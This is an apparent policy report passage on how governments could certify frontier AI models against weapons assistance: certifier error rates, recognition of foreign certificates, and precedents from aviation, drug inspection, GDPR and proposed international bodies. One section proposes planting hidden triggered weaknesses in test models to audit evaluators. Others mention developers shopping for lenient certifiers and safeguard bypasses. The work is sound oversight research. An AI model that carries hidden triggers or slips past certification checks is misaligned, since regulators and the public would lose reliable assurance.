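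### Three certifiers and their mistakes

Disagreement between certifiers can be useful if it exposes a mistake. How useful it is depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three certifiers test Tallis's model. Each wrongly passes 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. For now, assume their mistakes are independent, so an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by another.

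If a single pass lets Tallis sell everywhere, a dangerous model is stopped only when all three certifiers catch it. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the model gets through 27.1 percent of the time. A safe model is blocked only when all three fail it by mistake, which happens 0.1 percent of the time.

If all three must pass the model, the figures change places. A dangerous model gets through only 0.1 percent of the time, but the certifiers block 27.1 percent of safe models. A majority rule is a compromise. The chance that at least two of the three make a mistake is

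3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so a dangerous model gets through 2.8 percent of the time, and a safe one is blocked equally often.

The majority rule produces the fewest mistakes overall if safe and dangerous models are equally common, but passing a dangerous model can do more harm than failing a safe one. If a safe model fails, Tallis can appeal, and it loses a few months' sales. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It would be reasonable to require all three passes before Tallis publishes a model's weights, but only a majority for a model it hosts itself, because it can withdraw that model later.

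### Shared tools and shared mistakes

Real certifiers would not be independent of one another, because they would share testing tools. NAAIMES recommends two shared software packages, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. CAISI used Inspect for several tests of GLM-5.2. In the July 2025 exercise, British, European and Australian testers all used an American version of one of the puzzle sets. A flaw in any of these tools could mislead several governments in the same way.

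Suppose half of each certifier's mistakes come from a shared flaw. The flaw makes all three miss a dangerous model in 5 percent of cases, and in the remaining cases each makes enough mistakes of its own to bring its total to 10 percent. The table also shows the results if four fifths of the mistakes are shared.

| Rule | Dangerous model gets through: independent mistakes | Half shared | Four fifths shared |
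|---|---|---|---|
| One pass is enough | 27.1% | 19.2% | 13.9% |
| Two of three must pass it | 2.8% | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| All three must pass it | 0.1% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

(For safe models that the certifiers wrongly block, swap the top and bottom rows.)

When half the mistakes are shared, the strictest rule lets a dangerous model through one time in 20 instead of one in 1,000. When four fifths are shared, three certifiers do little better than one, which would miss 10 percent of dangerous models. Tallis still has to deal with three governments, but the public gets hardly any extra protection.

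There is still a good argument for shared tools, because homemade software has bugs and a widely used package has more people looking for them. Suppose a common tool halved each certifier's error rate to 5 percent, but every remaining mistake affected all three. A dangerous model would then get through 5 percent of the time under any rule. That is better than relying on one certifier with a 10 percent error rate, but worse than a majority vote of three independent certifiers with that same rate.

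The Llama exercise shows that independent testing can help expose mistakes. Singapore's score stood out because the other two institutes had set up the test differently. If all three had used Singapore's original settings, they would probably have agreed on a score near 90 percent, and nobody would have looked for a mistake. Certifiers could share their record-keeping and definitions of success while writing some of their own tasks and trying their own attacks. In 2024, 32 of the British institute's 47 hacking challenges were already private tasks of its own.

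### Choosing the weakest certifier

Now suppose State F's certifier misses 40 percent of dangerous models, while those in A and D still miss 10 percent. If Tallis needs only one certificate and may choose where to apply, it can go to F. A dangerous model then gets through 40 percent of the time, however careful the certifiers in A and D are.

The problem is worse still if Tallis can apply to one certifier after another until one approves. The chance that at least one of the three misses the danger is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 51.4 percent. Tallis could do this without knowing which certifier is weakest and without any bad intention, since it may sincerely believe that A and D were wrong.

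A majority rule limits the damage but doesn't remove it. With F as one of the three, a dangerous model gets two passes 8.2 percent of the time, only slightly better than relying on A alone. Requiring all three passes lowers this to 0.4 percent but also blocks many safe models.

Repeated applications to a single careful certifier can have a similar effect. If Tallis resubmits a dangerous model after each failure with a trivial change, and each test has an independent 10 percent chance of missing the problem, the model is more likely than not to pass by the seventh attempt. In practice, a competent tester would remember the first failure, but a tester in another country wouldn't know about it unless someone was required to report it.

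## Accepting another state's certificate

State D's testers would know that Tallis's model had already failed in State A if the two governments exchanged findings. D could go further and rely on A's work instead of repeating it. Belfield expects developers to favor this because they won't want many rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. The risk to D depends on how much of A's work it accepts.

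### Results, certificates and whole regimes

D can recognize A's test results, using A's scores but reaching its own verdict. If both states apply the same requirement, D can instead recognize A's certificate, so A's verdict also counts in D. Recognition is mutual if A does the same for D. If the two states have different rules, D can declare A's whole regime equivalent and admit any model that satisfies A's rules.

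| What D accepts | What D must trust | Who can withdraw | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's test results | A's testers are competent and honest | D, by ordering its own tests | At once, because D kept the final decision |
| A's certificate | A also applies the pass mark properly and will act if someone finds a flaw later | A can cancel the certificate everywhere; D can suspend it only as the agreement allows | Hours or days under an emergency clause; leaving the agreement usually takes months |
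| A's whole regime | A's laws and regulators are good enough and will stay that way | D alone | As fast as D's own procedures allow, unless D has promised notice |

Equivalence is convenient for D because it needs no treaty, but Tallis could lose access to D's market over something unrelated to its model. In June 2019 the EU let its equivalence decision for Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a broader treaty with Switzerland. The dispute had little to do with how Switzerland supervised its exchanges.

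### Aviation: Article 33 and the state of design

The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires every aircraft on an international flight to carry a certificate of airworthiness from the state that registered it. Under Article 33, other member states must recognize the certificate, but only if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as the convention's minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets those standards.

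Articles 39 and 40 cover aircraft that fall short of an international standard. The certificate must list every shortcoming, and the aircraft may enter another country only with that country's permission. A's certificate for Tallis could similarly list what A had not tested, such as the safeguards in Telugu, and D could refuse the model because of those gaps.

Article 3 of ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) excludes aircraft in military, customs and police service. A weapons-assistance ban with the same exclusion would not cover any model that A's army ran for itself.

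The 1944 text does not specify who should approve an aircraft's design. Later ICAO standards give that job to the state of design, the state with authority over the organization responsible for the design. For Boeing this is the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for each new model. The state of registry then certifies each individual aircraft that matches the approved design.

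Before other countries register a new Boeing model, their authorities usually "validate" the FAA's type certificate. They start from the FAA's file and examine more closely whatever is new or worrying. Agreements between pairs of countries determine how much of the FAA's work they repeat. The FAA's *AC 21-18* (1982), a circular on these agreements, describes them as technical arrangements rather than trade deals. They were meant to spare manufacturers from repeating the full set of tests in every importing country while still satisfying that country's safety standards.

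State A's role would be closest to that of the state of design. Validation would give D more than A's verdict but less than its raw results, and D would still need engineers who knew which parts of the file to distrust.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

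China grounded the aircraft the next day. American officials initially saw "no basis" for doing the same, Rappler reports. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acted on March 12, and Canada and the United States followed on March 13. Spire's *Boeing 737 MAX flies again* found that MAX flights fell from 1,400 a day to zero within a week.

China could ground MAX jets on its own register without anyone's permission because it had issued their certificates. A ban on foreign-registered aircraft is harder to reconcile with Article 33. However, Article 1 gives every state sovereignty over its airspace, and Article 9 lets a state restrict flights immediately for public safety, provided it treats the aircraft of all other states alike.

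The authorities took much longer to agree that the MAX was safe again.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | March 13, 2019 | November 18, 2020 |
| Canada | March 13, 2019 | January 20, 2021 |
| European Union | March 12, 2019 | January 27, 2021 |
| China | March 11, 2019 | December 2021 |

Brazil cleared the Boeing 737 MAX a week after the FAA did. In China, passenger flights did not resume until January 2023, according to The Fiji Times' *Boeing 737 MAX returns to China*.

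EASA assigned about 20 experts to its own assessment of the 737 MAX, which took around 20 months. Before clearing the plane, the agency wanted to understand both crashes, approve Boeing's design changes, finish an independent review of the design and make sure pilots had adequate training, according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*. Transport Canada (2020) also did its own validation and worked on emergency procedures that would apply only in Canada. One of these let pilots silence a false stall warning that might distract them.

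Patrick Ky, EASA's director, told the European Parliament that the 2011 safety agreement between the EU and the United States had gradually reduced his agency's involvement in aircraft that the FAA approved. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that he promised a more independent role. Recognizing FAA approvals had saved EASA work but left it with less knowledge of its own when it needed to question the FAA.

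EASA accepted some of the FAA's work. Under its *SD 2021-01* (2021), foreign airlines could fly the MAX to Europe if their home authority had ordered the same modifications as the FAA, and EASA accepted the FAA's pilot training as equivalent to its own. State D could likewise use some of the tests behind A's verdict on Tallis, even if it distrusted the verdict itself.

The FAA also invited foreign authorities to examine its original certification of the 737 MAX. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists experts from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan and Singapore among the members of this joint review. The review took place after the aircraft had begun carrying passengers and would have been more useful before then.

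### What a right to suspend protects and costs

When China grounded the MAX, it knew little more than that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after takeoff. The FAA waited for satellite data and wreckage evidence that connected the accidents. It is reasonable for a certifier to wait for proof, but passengers bear the risk in the meantime. A right to suspend lets a foreign government decide how long its own people should bear that risk. The right also puts pressure on the original certifier, because an American certificate is of little use to Boeing if the rest of the world ignores it.

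The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion. Most of that was due to a real defect, but some of the later delay may have had other causes. China cleared the plane more than a year after the FAA did, during a period of poor relations with Washington, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that delay was due to technical concerns.

A dispute between the United States and Canada in 2026 involved a more obvious misuse of certification. On January 29, President Trump threatened to decertify all Canadian-made aircraft unless Canada certified several business jets from the American company Gulfstream. More than 5,400 Canadian-made aircraft were on the US register. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told Fortune (2026) that decertifying aircraft for trade reasons would be unprecedented.

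Canada approved the last two Gulfstream models on February 23, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). The FAA itself had certified them only conditionally. AM 920 The Answer's *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* reports that Gulfstream had until the end of 2026 to prove that the jets worked properly when ice might form in the fuel system. A third country would find it hard to rely on a certificate issued 25 days after Trump's tariff threat, even if Canada had good technical reasons for its approval.

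An AI treaty could let D suspend A's certificate at once but require D to send A its evidence within a week. The suspension could lapse after, say, 60 days unless D had confirmed the problem in its own tests. The treaty should also require D to treat its own developers' models the same way, which goes further than Article 9 of the Chicago Convention. These conditions would not stop a president determined to use safety as a bargaining chip, but they would make it harder to pretend that the dispute was about safety.

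A mistaken suspension would usually do less lasting damage in AI than in aviation. Tallis could restore a hosted model within hours, while airlines have to take parked aircraft out of storage and retrain pilots.

### Drug factories: 21 years from signature to full use

In May 1998 the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement with an annex on inspections of drug factories. The annex gave them three years to establish that their inspectorates were equivalent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not complete the assessments, and the annex never fully took effect.

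The project revived after Congress passed a law in 2012 that let the FDA rely on inspections by foreign authorities able to meet American requirements. In 2014 FDA staff began observing the audits that European inspectorates carry out on one another. A new annex took effect on November 1, 2017, when the FDA recognized eight EU countries. The FDA recognized the last EU country, Slovakia, on July 11, 2019.

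The agreement covers findings about factories, such as whether a plant keeps its equipment clean and its records accurate. It still does not oblige either side to approve the other's medicines, and it excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs. Either side can send its own inspectors to a factory in the other's territory if it has a reason. Both sides avoid many duplicate inspections, and European importers no longer have to retest every batch from the United States.

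The FDA had to judge 28 national inspectorates, and it made more progress by watching inspectors at work than by comparing laws. State D could judge AI institutes the same way, and it would have far fewer to assess. But it could not take two decades, because testing methods would change many times before it finished.

### Common Criteria: recognition with a ceiling

Governments also certify the security of firewalls, smart cards and other computer products, using an international standard called the Common Criteria. A licensed laboratory tests the product and a national body issues the certificate. Since 1998 a group of countries has accepted one another's certificates, so a company doesn't need to repeat the evaluation in each of those countries.

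The standard has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more deeply, not necessarily that it has more security features. Members recognized certificates up to EAL4 until 2014, when a new arrangement lowered the general limit to EAL2. They now recognize higher levels only if the evaluation followed detailed requirements that members helped write for that type of product.

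The members narrowed the arrangement because they wanted evaluations that different laboratories could reproduce, and evaluations at the higher levels depend more on the individual evaluator's judgment. Some European countries kept a separate agreement to recognize each other's certificates at higher levels, especially for smart cards, where their laboratories had long experience with the same attacks.

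A member may also refuse a certificate when it plans to use the product to protect classified information. The refusal applies only to that use, so the member can still accept the same certificate when the product is for an ordinary office.

This is a discouraging precedent for weapons tests. Governments readily accept one another's certificates for shallow examinations of ordinary products, but do the deep or secret examinations themselves. Testing whether Tallis's model helps someone make nerve agent requires a deep examination and probably secret information. The European smart-card agreement is more encouraging, because it suggests that a small group of states with similar skills can recognize more of one another's certificates than a large group can.

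### Recognition clauses in existing AI laws

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows foreign organizations to work as "notified bodies", which check certain high-risk AI systems before sale. The EU must first have an agreement with the organization's country, and the organization must meet the EU's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. A testing firm in State A could then examine a product for the European market, but it would apply EU rules rather than State A's.

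The clause would not help Tallis sell its frontier model. Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises directly.

California's SB 53 allows a narrow form of equivalence. The state's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's own rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The federal requirements must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard must declare this, and violates California's law if it then fails to meet that standard.

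The office must revoke the designation if the federal rules no longer qualify. This duty is a better safeguard than a power to revoke would be, because it gives officials who want to avoid a quarrel with the federal government less excuse to wait. But the federal rules don't have to require reports to California, so the state might hear about an incident late. The provision also doesn't cover foreign laws or a developer's other safety duties.

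In October 2026, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. California might be able to designate this requirement, but it would have to check whether "security incidents" included the loss-of-control cases that its own law covers.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests building on ILAC and IAF, the existing networks through which national accreditation bodies accept one another's oversight of laboratories and certifiers, but says that these networks must be extended to AI. It also proposes joint certification of a company's management system and its product. That could work well for routine matters such as record-keeping. However, accreditation mainly shows that a laboratory can carry out a known method, and governments have not agreed on a method for weapons tests. *A Structured Approach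 to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that without standard methods, others will struggle to verify or reproduce the evidence.

### Proposals for the AI institutes

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that the EU AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute recognize each other's evaluation results. The two would also agree on who evaluates which systems and how to report the findings. They could start with a memorandum of understanding. The British institute's experience with chemical and biological tests would help the AI Office, which had not yet run any technical evaluations when the brief appeared.

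However, the brief recommends that each institute do its own evaluations where these need sensitive information or special access to a model, such as pre-release tests for national security threats. It would also let each side set risk thresholds to suit its own priorities. These exceptions cover much of what a weapons-assistance certificate would need, so under this plan Britain and the EU could share a good deal of evidence about Tallis's model but would still have to make their own decisions about weapons.

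On November 9, 2026, nine governments and nine companies agreed in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Britain, France, Japan and Canada signed, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China and Google are not listed as signatories.

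The declaration also commits its signatories to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" allows D to adopt A's standards, but the text does not oblige D to accept A's results or certificates.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. It placed each country in one of five tiers on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 31, 2026, and gave no overall scores. One indicator combines mutual recognition of certificates with dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries, or at most seven, had "relatively stable arrangements" in these areas.

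Even that small number probably overstates how much recognition there is. A country can reach the second-highest tier, which counts as stable, without any recognition agreement, through joint investigations with other countries, decisions against foreign AI providers and a way to handle cross-border disputes or market access. The indicator's only test of recognition is whether the national accreditation body has joined an IAF or ILAC arrangement, which is possible even if the country has never certified an AI model.

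The World Internet Conference report recommends that governments begin by exchanging methods and testing models together, then "gradually explore" recognizing results. That order makes sense because the AI institutes' joint exercises have shown how easily two competent teams can get different scores from the same model.

### Recognizing a secret test

A could send D the result of a weapons test without the questions, but D would then have little way to judge whether the questions were good. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American institutes could safely give the other members of their international network.

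Standards, definitions of incidents and testing software are safe to share by default. Detailed test methods and test results for models already released need a case-by-case decision. The methods are sensitive because techniques that draw out a dangerous ability could help a criminal do the same. Test results from before release and access to unreleased models should be the most restricted, because a leak could help rival companies or states. Thurnherr suggests a government might still share such information with individual allies.

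A certificate issued before release would depend on this restricted information. D could ask A to let cleared specialists read the transcripts in A's offices, which a treaty might allow. If A refused, D could still give A's testers an exam to check whether they were generally competent.

The OPCW already tests chemistry laboratories by sending them samples without saying which relevant chemicals they contain. Laboratories must keep performing well to stay on its approved list. When inspectors collect real samples for outside analysis, at least two approved laboratories examine them.

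For AI, D could prepare models with hidden weaknesses and mix them in with the models A ordinarily tests. D could do this without involving real weapons, for example by training a model to refuse questions about a harmless laboratory procedure unless the user phrased them in an unusual way. D would then see whether A's testers found the weakness.

Suppose D uses 20 such models and A must find at least 16 of the weaknesses. If A misses each weakness with probability *m*, independently of the others, its chance of passing is the sum of the chances of zero to four misses:

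P(pass) = Σ C(20, *k*) × *m*^*k* × (1 − *m*)^(20−*k*), for *k* = 0 to 4

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* models from 20. A careful authority that misses 10 percent would pass about 96 percent of the time, while a poor one that misses 40 percent would pass only about 5 percent of the time. A shorter exam is less fair to careful authorities. With ten models and a pass mark of nine, the same careful authority would fail about a quarter of the time.

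This kind of exam measures skill at finding gaps that D has planted, and A's testers may be better at that than at biology. It also can't show that A reports honestly on Tallis, its most valuable company. D would have to check that with occasional tests of its own. For weapons, it would be safest to recognize detailed results within a small group of states whose specialists can read one another's transcripts. Other states could accept the group's certificates but keep the right to suspend them. Rivals such as the United States and China might allow only planted models and jointly written tests.

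### A model that changes every week

Suppose A needs four weeks for a full test and Tallis updates its model every week. By the time A issues a certificate, Tallis's customers are using a version that A has not tested. Recognition lengthens the delay if D needs another week to consider A's findings.

A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product. If the developer makes a minor change, it can submit an analysis of the effects and have the certifier add the new version to the certificate, but a major change requires a new evaluation. The FDA lets makers of AI-based medical devices describe planned changes in advance, along with how they will test them, and then make the changes without applying again.

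Tallis could use a similar plan for routine updates. A and D would agree on a short set of automated tests, which Tallis would run on every new version under A's supervision. D would receive the scores the same day. The model would need a full test if the scores changed a lot, if it received new training on biology or hacking, or if it gained a new tool that let it act on its own. The World Internet Conference report also recommends reviewing major updates and retesting after a developer fixes a problem, but it doesn't say which updates count as major.

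D should compare each version with the last one that A fully tested. Suppose a rise of three points on a hacking test triggers a new examination, and Tallis's score rises by one point a week. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one would trigger an examination in the third week, whereas comparing it with the previous week's version would never trigger one, even after the score had risen by 20 points.

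The certificate also has to cover the safeguards around the model. Tallis could loosen a classifier without changing the model's weights, and the fingerprint would still match. A and D would therefore need a record of the classifier's version, its settings and the instructions that Tallis gives the model before each conversation. Tallis should need A's approval before loosening the safeguards, but if it found a dangerous bypass, it should be able to tighten them immediately and send A the details afterward.

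## Lead authorities, joint assessments and an international certifier

Under mutual recognition, each state issues its own certificate, and states then try to make one of them count elsewhere. Governments could instead arrange for Tallis to get a single answer from the start. They could let one regulator decide for a group of countries, send one team to collect evidence for all of them, or set up an international body above the national regulators.

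### How the EU chooses a lead regulator

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a company that handles personal data in several EU countries deals mainly with a lead authority, the regulator in the country of its main establishment. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides how and why the company uses the data, and has the power to carry out those decisions, that office counts instead.

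A foreign company with no European headquarters has no lead authority, so every national regulator can act against it. Italy could therefore act against ChatGPT on its own in March 2023. OpenAI later made Ireland its European headquarters. When the Italian regulator closed its case in December 2024, it sent the file to the Irish regulator to deal with any continuing violations.

The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. An objection must be "relevant and reasoned", so a regulator has to give grounds for it. If the lead accepts the objection, it circulates a new draft and the others have two more weeks. If it doesn't, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where the national regulators sit together. The board has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority and can extend that by a month. After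 that, a simple majority is enough. The lead must then issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

The board has used this power against the Irish regulator several times. In December 2020 the regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. After the board's ruling in 2021, it fined the company €225 million. The regulator also did not want to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but the board disagreed, and in 2023 the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion.

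If the parties to a weapons-assistance ban copied this procedure, State A would test Tallis's model and send C and D a draft certificate with the evidence. D might object that A had tested the safeguards only in English. If A refused to do more, the parties would vote. This is still a home-state rule, but D could appeal and Tallis would get one final decision.

EU countries accept being outvoted because they share a legislature and a court. State A might not let foreign governments vote on whether its most valuable company could release a product. Governments without testers would also be guessing when they voted. The parties could restrict voting to states whose specialists had read the transcripts, but then State E, which has no institute and may suffer the attack, would have no vote.

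### The complaints about Ireland

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a country of just over five million people became the lead regulator for much of the world's technology industry. Critics soon complained that it was slow. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems first complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States in June 2013, and Meta was fined for them almost ten years later. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved.

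The Irish regulator disputed such figures. It had to give companies a fair hearing, and they had the money to challenge every step in court. Schrems's complaint went to the EU's highest court twice. The regulator has also imposed most of the largest fines under the GDPR, and it can move quickly. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok model on Europeans' posts, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice.

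Part of the trouble was that the GDPR sets deadlines for objections and for the board, but requires only that the lead authority produce its draft "without delay". The EU has since adopted a regulation, which will apply from April 2027, that generally gives the lead authority 12 to 15 months for an investigation, with extensions for complex cases. Even 12 months would be too long for an AI model, because Tallis might have replaced it by then.

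The GDPR also has an emergency procedure, which lets any affected regulator impose temporary measures on its own territory for up to three months. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used this procedure in July 2023 to ban Meta from behavioral advertising without users' consent. It fined Meta a million kroner a day for ignoring the ban. In October the board told Ireland to extend the ban to everywhere the GDPR applies. For AI models, the equivalent would be letting State D suspend State A's certificate.

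The EU's AI Act puts the European Commission, rather than a national lead authority, in charge of general-purpose models, so Tallis cannot choose its regulator by choosing where to rent an office. The parties to a worldwide ban have no equivalent of the Commission.

### One audit for five regulators

Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share inspections of companies that make medical devices. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in full operation since 2017, a manufacturer hires an auditing firm that the five regulators have approved. The auditor checks the company against an international standard for quality management and the extra requirements of each country where it sells. One report then goes to all the regulators concerned. The auditor returns every year and repeats the full audit every third year.

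The regulators also agreed on how to score faults. A first fault in an area that directly affects the device, such as design or production, usually scores 3. The auditor adds a point if the fault is a repeat, another if the company had no written procedure, and another if it shipped defective devices, to a maximum score of 5. The auditor must warn the regulators within five working days if there is a single 5 or three 4s.

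Each of the five regulators still decides how to use the audit, and a good result doesn't oblige any of them to let a device onto its market. Canada has required the audit since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. The American FDA accepts the audit report in place of its routine inspections, but sends its own inspectors if it suspects a problem.

A joint assessment could save Tallis considerable time. If a common set of weapons tests takes 20 days and each of five governments wants two days of its own tests, five separate teams would need 110 days of testing between them, while one joint team would need 30. The governments could still reach different verdicts from the same evidence. If A passed the model and D failed it, the cause would have to be their pass marks or the two days of tests each had added.

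A joint assessment also needs some limit on repeat testing, or governments will join it and then repeat the tests themselves. Trager and colleagues point to the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose members are not allowed to repeat one another's tests of electrical products. An AI agreement could allow an exception when a government has specific evidence that the joint team was wrong.

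The medical program is a weaker precedent for the tests themselves, because its auditors examine how a company works rather than whether its device is safe. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German firm TÜV Rheinland was certifying its quality system. The company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, before the single audit program existed, but a company that hid evidence from a single audit could now deceive five countries at once.

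For weapons tests, government specialists should probably do the joint assessment themselves, since a private firm that Tallis chose and paid would have an interest in keeping its client. Several institutes have practiced working this way in the international network's joint exercises. However, State A would have to let foreign specialists see unreleased models, and some governments would want to run their most secret test questions with nobody else present.

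### A certifier of states

In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would avoid much of this problem by certifying states instead of testing Tallis's model. Inspectors would examine whether State A had passed laws that met international standards and whether its regulator could enforce them. State A would then regulate Tallis.

The proposal sketches what those laws might require. A developer would need one license to operate and another for each model above a set amount of training computation. Before training, it would tell the regulator what data and hardware it planned to use, and it or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. Large data centers would also need licenses. They would have to account for their chips, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report any customer training a frontier model. Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 operations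 as an example of the threshold for models, but expected the number to change. California and South Korea now use a figure 100 times higher.

Certified states would then restrict trade with uncertified ones. They would refuse products that relied on any AI supplied by those states, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them. Membership could depend on having these restrictions in domestic law. Governments often fail to punish one another because each hopes another will bear the cost. Under this rule, the restrictions would apply automatically unless a government changed its law.

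A small country with no developer large enough to justify its own regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies, while keeping only the job of imposing penalties for itself. Larger countries would do their own monitoring, which would keep foreign inspectors away from their companies' secrets. The plan excludes AI that governments build for their armies and intelligence services.

### The three bodies it copies

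Trager and colleagues modeled the organization on the UN's aviation agency (ICAO), its shipping agency (the International Maritime Organization, or IMO), and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. All three assess states and leave punishment to other governments.

| Body | What it examines | What can happen to a state that does badly |
|---|---|---|
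| ICAO | How well a state oversees its airlines and airports | Other states keep its airlines out |
| IMO | Whether a state carries out the shipping conventions it has joined | Other states' ports detain its ships or turn them away |
| FATF | A state's laws against money laundering, and whether they work | It goes on a "grey" or "black" list, and foreign banks become wary |

In aviation, an international finding doesn't necessarily settle whether a country's oversight is adequate, because a government with its own experts may go on disagreeing for years. In June 2015 ICAO announced a significant safety concern about Thailand's oversight of its airlines. That December the American FAA, which makes its own assessments, barred Thai airlines from starting new routes to the United States. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, after Thailand had rechecked its airlines, but the FAA kept its restriction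 until 2025.

The FATF cannot fine anyone, but listing a country can damage its economy. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Turkey and South Africa have both been grey-listed. The United States never has, although evaluators in 2016 gave it a failing grade for letting people hide who owned companies. An AI organization might also find it easier to decertify a mid-sized economy than a superpower.

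Trager and colleagues give figures to show that the model works. Accidents in civil aviation fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers multiplied many thousandfold. Countries' compliance with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Better engines and radar must account for some of the fall in accidents, and a country can comply with the FATF on paper without catching many money launderers. Trager and colleagues note that the FATF's effect on crime is hard to measure.

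### What it would do for the four states

If A, B, C and D all held certificates, D would have some reason to trust A's regulator without repeating its work. B would have to check who was training models in its data centers, and C who was running models in its own. If Tallis moved to State F, which offers quick approvals and no real tests, the organization could refuse to certify F. Tallis would then lose its customers in D, which removes most of the reason to move.

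State E, which has no sales to block, could also gain a representative on the organization's board. Trager and colleagues want the board to include countries without frontier developers. They would also reserve places for the most advanced AI states, which might otherwise refuse to join. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly reserves places for the leading nuclear states.

The plan doesn't settle which certified state handles Tallis's model. A would license Tallis because the company is based there, and B's law would require a license for the same training run because the computers are there. The plan has no procedure for resolving the conflict if A approves the run and B refuses. If each state assumed that the other was testing the model, both might still pass an inspection of their laws and staffing.

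Its trade rules and penalties use different connecting factors. States would admit a product only if any AI used in developing it had been trained in a certified state, so B's certification is decisive. But where the organization monitors a company, the "home state" imposes the penalties. If B lost its certificate, D would have to refuse Tallis's model even if A had an excellent regulator that had tested it thoroughly. The organization could fix this by making one state responsible for each model and certifying that state only after checking that it had done the work.

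### Why the plan might fail

If the United States or China stayed out, members would have to refuse American or Chinese products that contained AI, which now include a great deal of software and a growing share of other goods. A group of medium-sized economies could hurt itself more than it hurt the United States. Trager and colleagues recognize that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation, and suggest starting with a small group and adding members later. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think that a few major players could be enough to begin, but those are the hardest countries to recruit.

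One country's departure could also lead others to leave. Suppose complying costs State F $6 billion a year, and losing access to the members' markets would cost it $10 billion, so F complies. If a member that accounts for half of F's trade with the group leaves, exclusion would cost F only $5 billion, and F would save money by leaving too. Its departure would make leaving cheaper for the next country. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

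The import ban would be hard to enforce even if every member stayed. A customs officer can inspect a crate of water pumps but can't tell whether the engineer who designed them used an uncertified model. Forestry partly solves a similar problem by requiring every company that handles certified timber to record where it came from. Doing the same for AI would require records from every designer, programmer and advertising agency in the supply chain. If China were uncertified, one programmer who had downloaded Kimi K3 could make a whole product illegal to import. A weapons-assistance ban could work with far fewer checks. Members could block access to uncertified models without checking products for their use, because the danger comes from the models' answers.

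The trade restrictions might also face a legal challenge. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade rules permit them because the rules include exceptions for protecting life and for essential security. Those exceptions do not cover arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, and a state that lost its certificate after displeasing a large member would allege both.

Other proposals would involve companies or researchers directly. In 2023, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of AI developers and independent evaluators to coordinate tests for large-scale risks. It could organize joint assessments, but governments would be unlikely to let developers vote on their own certificates. Trager and colleagues also discuss a shared laboratory, similar to the CERN physics center near Geneva. The laboratory could develop better tests without regulating anyone.

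### The Call for Control

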